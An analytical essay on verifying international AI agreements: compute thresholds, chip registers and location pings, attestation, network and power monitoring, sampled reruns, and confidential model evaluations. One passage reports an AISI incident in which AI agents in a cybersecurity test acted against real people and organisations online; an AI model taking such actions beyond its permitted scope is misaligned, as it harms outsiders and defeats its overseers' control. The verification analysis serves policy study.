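xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own models, called Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic contracted to use the whole site. Satellite pictures from before and after the deal would probably look much the same.

The same chips can serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and military programmes. War on the Rocks suggests that a monitor checking whether a declared training run had stayed below a limit might want to know how many chips the site held, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were computing. An outside observer can estimate the number of chips from the size of the building and its power supply, but would need the operator's help with the rest.

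Outsiders can learn little about any one model from even a good estimate of a company's chips. The supply limits how much compute a training run can use, but the company may use most of its chips for something else. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that it had trained its Mythos model with around 10²⁷ FLOP. He may be right about Mythos, but McCandlish says that people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses for training.

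In a hypothetical disclosure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for research that makes models more capable and 19 per cent to serve customers, while 7 per cent sits idle. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish such figures regularly and an independent auditor to check them. An auditor is needed because a company could change these shares greatly without altering the building or its electricity bill.

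AI only partly reverses the usual pattern of visible tests and hidden production. Outsiders can see the capacity to produce AI models much better than they can see AI tests, but they cannot see production itself. They have the same difficulty with a missile factory that switches to making tractors, although there they can eventually see the tractors leave the factory.

### Two ways a model differs from a missile

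Countries normally flight-test a new missile before producing it in large numbers, so a ban on tests can stop a new design from entering service. AI developers can evaluate early versions of a model during training, but even then the model they evaluate already exists. A ban on evaluations would leave them with the same model and less knowledge of what it could do.

AI proposals therefore tend to require tests, whereas arms treaties restricted them. Baker gives the example of a rule that training must stop once a model's offensive cyber capabilities reach a certain level on an agreed benchmark. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to test, before wide deployment, whether a model would help people get weapons of mass destruction. Under either rule, a developer might be tempted to skip the test or misreport the result, and neither would produce a physical signal like the seismic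 waves from an underground nuclear test.

Private testing also prevents the gradual loss of confidence that Potter hoped a ban on flight tests would cause. An AI developer can test a forbidden model every day in the building where it was trained, and so can be as confident in it as in a legal one.

The second difference is that a finished model needs no production line. A model with 4 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a 4-terabyte file. It would fit on a portable drive or pass through a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about nine hours. Monitoring the gate, as inspectors did at Votkinsk, would achieve little, because a model can leave through the same cable as the company's email.

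A stolen copy of an AI model still needs chips to run. A thief with a few dozen chips might use the model for one attack but could not serve millions of users or run thousands of agents at once. Counting chips therefore does more to limit how widely someone can use a model than who has it.

Capability can also spread without anyone copying the model file. A developer can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation) or adopt methods that a rival has already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. If that is right, following American work cuts the gap roughly in half, without China having to repeat all of that work. An agreement that monitored only the largest training runs would miss most of this spread.

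### Does training compute measure capability?

Governments have used training compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

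A compute threshold has practical advantages. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody can evaluate the model yet. Training compute also corresponds to chips and electricity, which outsiders have some hope of measuring.

In December 2026 Anthropic gave a strong reason to doubt that 10²⁶ FLOP is still the right number. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that it had used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms.

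*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that progress at about sixfold a year, so each year developers need about a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability. After two years, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴. The table shows how much the answer depends on the yearly rate, assuming the same chips as before and a 100-day run.

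| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed two years later | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7,200 | 10 MW |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 800 | 1.1 MW |
| Tenfold | 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW |

The first two rates match the range of two to six in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The third is the median from a cross-check that Ho and colleagues considered quite unreliable. They looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

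At the sixfold rate, a run that once needed 29,000 chips would need only 800. Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for uses of thousands of chips over several months, so a run this small would be outside their scope.

The sixfold rate may exaggerate what a small, secret project could do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Two such improvements account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it estimates. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If this is typical, someone who tries to reproduce a large model in a small run will not get the full 36-fold saving.

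Even as training becomes more efficient, the leading developers keep using more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. A fixed compute threshold could therefore still cover the largest runs while missing more and more models as capable as the largest ones of a few years earlier. Such a threshold would be somewhat useful in an agreement meant to slow a race at the frontier, but much less useful in one meant to prevent anyone from obtaining a particular dangerous AI capability, such as help with making a biological weapon.

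Anthropic's disclosure alarmed some people who had hoped to rely on compute limits. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it bad news for most proposed international agreements. One of them, Plan A, assumed that developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A assumed, some unmonitored clusters may already be big enough.

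Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, replied to backslashN that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities take. Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more. If Fable 5.0, one of those models, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov's numbers are guesses, but his reasoning is sound, and Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing figures for individual models. For now, the disclosure shows that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is too high to catch every frontier model, but it doesn't show that compute no longer matters.

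Chips can complete more operations per second by using shorter, less precise numbers. Nesov estimates that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers increases the rate about twofold on older Nvidia chips and 4.4-fold on the newer Rubin chips. A treaty that counted FLOP without specifying the precision would therefore treat very different runs as equal.

### What happens after the first training run

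Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan's figures show how much this stage can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capability.

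OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2's pretraining loss was little better than GPT-4's almost three years earlier. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. The timing is consistent with this shift having caused the speedup but does not prove that it did.

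Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so a threshold can include it. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that its figure of 10²⁶ includes it. This compute is harder to count because the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts, which is inference, and because a developer can add more of this training months after the first run. Inspectors would have to add up many separate pieces of work that look like ordinary use.

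Developers can also use compute to improve a model's answers after training, by letting it reason for longer or by running it many times and keeping the best result. A model that stayed under the training threshold might then perform like one that exceeded it. A limit on the total number of chips would restrain this somewhat, since longer reasoning needs more chips, but a limit on training runs would not.

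Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. This would account for algorithmic progress, because a more efficient training run would reach a lower loss. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Limiting the loss could even push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks might make models less safe. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including evaluations of finished models.

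Both proposals give up compute's main advantage for arms control, which is that outsiders can detect it. The most informative measures of a model seem to leave no physical trace. Nobody can measure a model's loss from outside the building, for example, and companies that measure it on different text will get figures that are hard to compare.

### Are AI chips like fissile material?

The argument for building an agreement around chips is modelled on nuclear safeguards. The IAEA tracks the scarce material that every bomb needs, and inspectors could similarly track the thousands of specialised chips that large-scale training needs. Data and code are much easier to move and hide than chips.

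Baker argues that verifying AI rules through chips would be no harder than problems states have already overcome. Governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers even disclosed their missile bases. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no more than that of nuclear safeguards. Inspectors would have no ready-made legal authority, but the strongest nuclear verification systems also grew out of weaker ones. Safeguards began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities.

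All this depends on preparations that governments have yet to complete. Engineers would have to develop secure ways to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and states would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later. Baker also assumes that nobody could evade the rules by using ordinary consumer chips, and accepts that governments are less willing to pay to verify AI than to verify nuclear weapons.

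Critics think nuclear weapons and AI are too different for such comparisons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and summarises their objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect. Private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the dangers, and the technology is changing quickly and unpredictably.

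Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ, because it supplies concepts, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss and shows which nuclear policies would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but a comparison that is useful mainly for its differences is no evidence that a policy that worked for uranium would work for AI.

The objection that AI is hard to detect applies more to finished models than to the clusters Baker discusses, which train the largest models. The objection about civilian use applies fully to chips. The War on the Rocks article places large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. It also argues that the politics of nuclear arms control may not carry over to AI. Some nuclear treaties rested on both sides accepting that neither could escape retaliation. If a lead in AI could turn into a lasting monopoly,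 the leader would have much less reason to accept limits.

A threshold is also harder to set for chips than for plutonium. A bomb uses up its plutonium, while a chip that has trained one model can start on another the next day. Physics sets a minimum for the amount of plutonium in a bomb, so inspectors can keep using a figure like 8 kg for decades. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the compute behind a dangerous AI model. Baker suggests lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. If they became six times more efficient each year, a threshold of 29,000 chips for a training run would have to fall to 800 within two years, bringing many more ordinary data centres under inspection.

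## How could the use of AI chips be verified?

A state could break a limit on AI training by using chips it never declared or by lying about what its declared chips were doing. Baker and colleagues expect a cheater to choose whichever method inspectors guard against less well. To find undeclared chips, inspectors have to follow sales records, shipments, electricity use and people. To check declared chips, they have to work out what ran on machines they can already visit.

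### Finding chips that nobody declared

Advanced AI chips are easiest to count at the factory, because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make the fast memory these chips use. Inspectors at these plants could enter each new chip in a register and update its owner and location at every sale until it was destroyed.

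A register that started today would miss the chips already sold. Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. It could identify which companies owned 15.7 million of them, but the data centres it had located held only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a serious search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. In the worst case, if these were all as fast as H100s and one owner had secretly gathered them, they could carry out 34 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, each lasting 100 days. Intelligence agencies could probably trace more chips than Epoch AI can from public sources.

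Satellites identify data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, so small ones are much harder to find. The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip, and Koopmanschap and Barten assume each needs about 1 kilowatt of power.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
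| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on an unusually small building | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 |

The main evidence for setting the threshold at 10 megawatts comes from a test of a computer program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. This is a single small study, but the cooling equipment gives a good physical reason for the result.

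Electricity records help in a similar way, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while an office uses much less after dark. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and a 0.1-megawatt data centre uses no more power than a mid-sized business. Foreign inspectors would also need the local electricity company to give them genuine records.

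Timing a chip's reply to a signal can help to prove where the chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server. Using several servers can narrow down the location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

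*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the secret key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracts it can make another machine answer in the chip's place. A smuggler can also leave the chip disconnected. Inspectors would then know to investigate, but not where to look. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that pings backed by physical inspections are the most practical way to check locations, but warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

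### American chip tracking in late 2026

The United States is introducing some of these tools to stop smuggling. On 16 November 2026 it began requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify who uses their chips, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Two weeks later Nvidia said it would make some foreign cloud companies use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a per cent of Epoch AI's worldwide count.

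A bill called the Chip Security Act would go further by requiring exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The bill is not yet law, but in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

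The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March let periodic audits count as a security mechanism. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. The objection is fair, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

These measures would provide only part of the verification an arms agreement needs. They help Washington find American chips abroad, but they give China no way to check that the United States has declared its own chips. They also do not count the chips China makes for itself.

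### People as evidence

Large AI projects involve many people who might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for three models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A government that hid a data centre under water might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, so even more people would know about it.

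Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies. They could also meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence a whistleblower. These methods need no new hardware, so states could start quickly. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small group and watch them closely. AI is also taking over more of the research, so future projects may need fewer people who could reveal them.

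Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if an agreement had to cover smaller and smaller clusters, the search for hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail. Even now, they cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. If inspectors could track every new chip from the factory, they would mostly need to search for chips made before the agreement. Nuclear inspectors would have much the same problem with old stocks of plutonium.

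### Attestation: evidence from inside the chip

Some AI chips leave the factory with a secret key built into the silicon. When such a chip starts up, it can check that its basic software carries an approved signature and refuse to load anything else, a feature called secure boot. It can then produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about what the hardware is or what it has run, such as the software it has just loaded.

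For a treaty, the statement would also have to identify the model and data, which it could do with hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. A developer could therefore prove that a chip had used a particular model without showing the model to anyone.

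Nvidia's H100 already has secure boot and a form of attestation, which mainly reassure companies that rent chips. Securing chips against a government that owns them and has a good laboratory is much harder. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security component in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found during 2024 in its own and a competitor's security technology.

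Owners usually cannot repair a hardware flaw, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An operator might also delete the statements that revealed a violation, so the chip would need to keep a tamper-resistant count of the statements it had issued. Ansari thinks the chips do not need to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later.

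### Network taps and power sensors

Inspectors could avoid relying on the chips' own security by attaching devices to the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway on all the data cables between a cluster and the outside world. The gateway would hash each message's contents and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator could watch the line carrying the hashes to make sure nothing else leaked. The gateway would also rewrite message headers and adjust timing, because either could carry hidden information.

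The design uses optical splitters so that each side can observe the other's equipment, and neither has to trust a processor that the other controls. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would not prevent secret calculations inside the cluster, but it would make it hard to get the results out. It would work only if inspectors also made sure that nobody carried a disk out or connected another cable.

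Taps inside the cluster could show more of the chips' work. But a tap on a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte disk every ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. Tapping the even faster links between chips would require engineers to redesign some of the most advanced equipment in the data centre.

Power use provides separate evidence, because training usually repeats the same cycle of calculations, which makes the electric current rise and fall in a regular pattern. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson trained a detector only on the declared work, idling and inference, to flag anything that looked different. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay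 of 3 seconds.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, which is good for one chip. If 10,000 chips each had a detector with the same error rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The experiment also used a model with only 168 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to a large cluster.

The method depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the operator secretly runs training during that recording, the detector can miss later training without any sign of failure. Inspectors can test the detector by running known training, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every such failure.

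*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the same rhythm at a larger scale. Its method caught most disguised training runs within a day in simulated power data, but deliberately varying the amount of work in each cycle made it less effective. Power sensors therefore seem useful for raising suspicion, but inspectors would still need to check what the chips had calculated.

### Why rerunning the same work gives different answers

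The most direct check is to run some of the declared work again and compare the results. But AI models do not always give the same answer twice, even with the same prompt and settings. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and adding them in a different order changes the rounding. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different answers.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way to tell this harmless variation from cheating. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each possible token a score, the software adds random noise, and the token with the highest total wins. If the operator records the seed, the number that generates the noise, a verifier can recreate exactly the same noise and calculate:

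gap = highest total in the verifier's rerun − rerun total of the token the operator reported

The gap is zero when both runs choose the same token, which happened more than 98 per cent of the time. Rounding errors mostly cause small gaps, which occur when two tokens are nearly tied. A different model causes larger gaps more often. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a declared model from a cheaper version compressed to 4-bit numbers.

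Checking an answer also takes less computation than generating it, because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them together. But Karvonen and colleagues found that, for one of their models, small changes in the settings were harder to detect when they compared results from different types of chip. A verification facility would therefore work best with the same type of chip as the cluster it checks.

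### One inference cluster, from record to result

Suppose a company declares that its cluster only answers customers' questions, using one approved model. The company first commits to a record of the work, in which each entry contains a prompt, the answer, the random seed and the hash of the model. Network taps hash the prompts and answers as they pass, and the company supplies hashes of the rest. The verifier receives the hashes, while the company keeps the originals. If the company later changes an entry, its hash will no longer match the one the verifier holds.

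The two sides wait until then to choose which entries to check. Each side picks a secret number and gives the other a hash of it. They then reveal the numbers and add them, and a computer uses the sum to select entries. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so neither can control the selection.

The operator sends the selected originals to a facility that both sides trust. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and guards the computers, while the operator controls what information leaves the building. The facility checks the originals against their hashes, reruns the prompts on the approved model and measures how much the results differ. It then reports only whether the sample passed, so the verifier cannot read the customers' prompts or copy the model.

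A small sample can be enough. If a fraction f of independent work units is false and the facility checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the units are false and the facility checks 300 at random, the probability of catching at least one false unit is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. This holds whether the cluster handled a million units or a billion. If only 0.1 per cent are false, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of catching one.

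The formula holds only if the operator cannot predict the sample and the facility recognises every false unit it checks. If the facility recognises only half of them, the probability of detection with 300 checks falls to about 78 per cent. The sampled units should also be spread across the month, since 300 consecutive requests from one hour would reveal little about the rest of it. Each unit should represent a similar amount of compute, or the operator could hide a large training run in one entry out of a million.

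This check cannot detect work that the operator never records. If the operator secretly trains a model on the cluster at night, every answer sampled from the daytime work can still be correct. Inspectors would have to compare the recorded work with the amount the chips could have done, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's accounts with its stocks.

The margin of error matters as much as at a plutonium plant. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, an error of 1 per cent equals 1,000 chips, which could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. That would hardly matter under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would be a serious violation of a limit of 10²⁴.

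Training is harder to check than inference. Developers save copies of a model at intervals, so a facility could pick two consecutive copies and rerun the training between them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to divide this work into blocks that several secure machines can check at the same time. But a dishonest developer might invent a record that passes the rerun without having done the declared training.

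Baker and colleagues list extra tests to prevent this, such as requiring a random order for the training data, but do not know which would be enough. Random ordering also does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates new data as it trains, and developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

### How the main proposals differ

In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues published an early list of methods, which relied mostly on inspectors, satellites, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Later proposals added more technology. A 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, for example, included "digital perimeters" that record a cluster's network traffic. The table is based on the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, who marked a method as included if a proposal had at least one version of it.

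| Method | Wasil and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of chip factories | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Interviews with staff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verification features inside chips | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring devices outside chips | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on data links between chips | No | Yes | No | Yes |
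| Rerunning declared work | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Baker and colleagues organise their methods into six layers: chip security features, network taps, power sensors and other physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They want each layer to detect violations by itself, so that an agreement could survive the failure of one. The three layers that rely on people could be ready first, while the other three need much more development.

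Scher and Thiergart emphasize physical access more, which they think can often replace technology that does not exist yet. For instance, inspectors could count chips and install cameras now. Scher and Thiergart also suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 might have fast links to each other, but a link outside the group just fast enough to carry text. The group could still serve customers but could not easily be used in a large training run, which usually requires chips to exchange far more data.

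That idea may not work for long, because developers are learning to train models over slower connections. Ansari reports that companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet links. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their maximum size, though lower limits would make chip tracking more intrusive.

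Ansari graded 20 hardware methods by readiness in April 2026. States could already use physical inspections and rough power monitoring, and location pings needed only some engineering. Workload attestation, reliable proof of how a model was trained, and tamper-resistant counting of FLOP inside chips still needed research, and these are among the methods a treaty would need most. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip methods would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

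Devices added to existing chips might be ready sooner. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years. In 2026, Ansari still classed such devices as research, and the devices' designers say strong protection against physical tampering could take several years.

Two companies were building test systems in the second half of 2026. Amodo's pilot, described in its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' comparison method on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices and publishes its findings, including failures. Amodo is promoting its own field and gives no results for either project. The attacks on Lucid's equipment should be especially informative because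 most of these methods have not yet been tested against a skilled opponent.

### What a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty with unusually low limits on training. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Under *Article IV*, in a version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance. A new international agency could ask for copies of the model and order a pause. Smaller runs would need no approval.

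The table shows what different limits would mean for inspectors, assuming, as before, that an H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The last two columns also assume that a cheater disguises the run as ordinary work in a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

| Training compute | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Share of the cluster's work | Random checks for a 95 per cent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
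| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 per cent | 9 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.29 per cent | About 1,030 |
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | 0.003 per cent | About 104,000 |

The number of checks is manageable even in the last row, because a large cluster answers far more than 104,000 requests. Accounting for unrecorded work would be much harder, because a total error of only 0.3 per cent could hide a banned run. An undeclared site with 290 chips would also be difficult to find, since it would be too small to identify reliably by satellite.

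The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. The limit applies to memory as well as speed, so a cluster of slower chips with a lot of memory would also count. The notes to Article V calculate that 16 H100s running at high efficiency would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for a ban. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore avoid the reporting rule fairly easily but could not complete a banned run quickly.

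Large data centres could stay in place and privately owned, as long as inspectors could monitor them with cameras, sensors and reruns. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger monitored facility and use them remotely. Under *Article VII*, chips that the agency could not verify would have to be switched off. This is blunt, but inspectors can confirm that a chip is off without solving most of the technical problems of checking what it runs.

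Other proposals would be easier to monitor. Andrea Miotti and colleagues, for example, would ban only training above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take about 290,000 H100s running for 100 days. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The ban would therefore leave much of today's frontier development legal, though the plan would also require licences for training from 10²⁵ FLOP.

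MIRI's draft relies on national authorities to find small clusters through sales records, interviews with technicians and police work, with international inspectors overseeing the search. This could work against a company or a smuggler, but it is much weaker against a government that wants to hide a few hundred chips, because that government would be running the search. The notes to *Article V* acknowledge this problem and cite intelligence agencies and challenge inspections as sources of further assurance.

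## What could an AI evaluation prove to another state?

Inspectors can check what a cluster's chips calculated by rerunning a sample of its work, but someone has to evaluate the resulting model to find out what it can do. Another state can observe a missile flight, but it normally learns of an evaluation only if the developer or its government publishes the result or invites outsiders to take part.

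Outsiders can occasionally notice an AI evaluation by accident. On 28 July 2026 the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. Outsiders would have had nothing to notice if AISI had disconnected the test from the internet.

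Suppose two rival states agree not to build models that can break into well-defended computer networks, and one offers an evaluation to show that its newest model cannot. The other needs to know whether the testers used that model, followed the procedure they reported, and got the best performance out of the model. It also has to judge whether the result predicts what the model would do outside the test.

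Scher and Thiergart regard confirming a model's identity and protecting each side's secrets as fairly narrow engineering problems. They think measuring a model's abilities properly is a much longer scientific task.

### Was it the right model?

A developer can commit to a model by publishing a hash of its parameters and of the software that runs it. If chips with attestation report the same hashes during the evaluation and when the model is in use, the testers evaluated the model that the developer deployed.

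In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought this was mostly solved in principle but needed another one to four years of work. The H100's secure mode then worked on only one chip at a time, but the largest models run on many.

A hash shows whether two models are identical, but not how similar they are. This matters because developers often change a model between outside testing and release. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026. OpenAI released the model in the middle of that month. If OpenAI had changed the model even slightly in between, the hashes would not have matched.

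Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a tamper-resistant record of every change to a model, so that a developer could show that the released model was the tested one with only small changes. An agreement could limit the size of those changes. But a little extra training can alter a model's behaviour a lot, so such a limit would be only a rough safeguard.

The larger problem is that a state can submit a genuine model and keep a better one secret. Intelligence agencies might notice the better model if the state used it widely in its economy or armed forces. Scher and Thiergart concede that two important uses, AI research and cyber operations, would be hard to detect.

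### Testing without giving away secrets

The developer does not want to hand over the model's parameters, since anyone who has them can run the model. The tester wants to keep the questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train the model to pass or fail. Questions about weapons might also reveal what the tester's government knows.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a partial solution called confidential computing, which newer AI chips support. Both sides inspect the test program. The developer then supplies the model, the tester supplies the questions, and the chip releases only the score. Because both sides approved the program, the arrangement also helps show that the testers followed the agreed procedure.

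AISI has piloted this approach with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. An article in Lawfare, an American law and national security publication, argues that it could work at scale today. That may well be true for a company and a regulator that want to cooperate. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the protection is unlikely to withstand everything a state could do to break it. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that the method would satisfy the United States and China.

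Rivals could instead use a jointly trusted facility, like the one for rerunning declared work. Testers there could do more than run a program that both sides approved in advance. A thorough evaluation may involve training the model further or examining its internal calculations, and it is hard to write all of this into such a program. Testers would still need the hashes to confirm that the developer brought the right model.

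Some simpler methods need no new technology. Inspectors could sit beside the developer's staff during the test, or repeat part of an evaluation that the developer already reported. If the public can use the model, outsiders can run the same questions and see whether it performs about as well as the tested version. Scher and Thiergart also mention stealing a rival's model and evaluating it in secret, which would keep the rival from staging the test but would do little to build trust.

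### Each state runs its own tests

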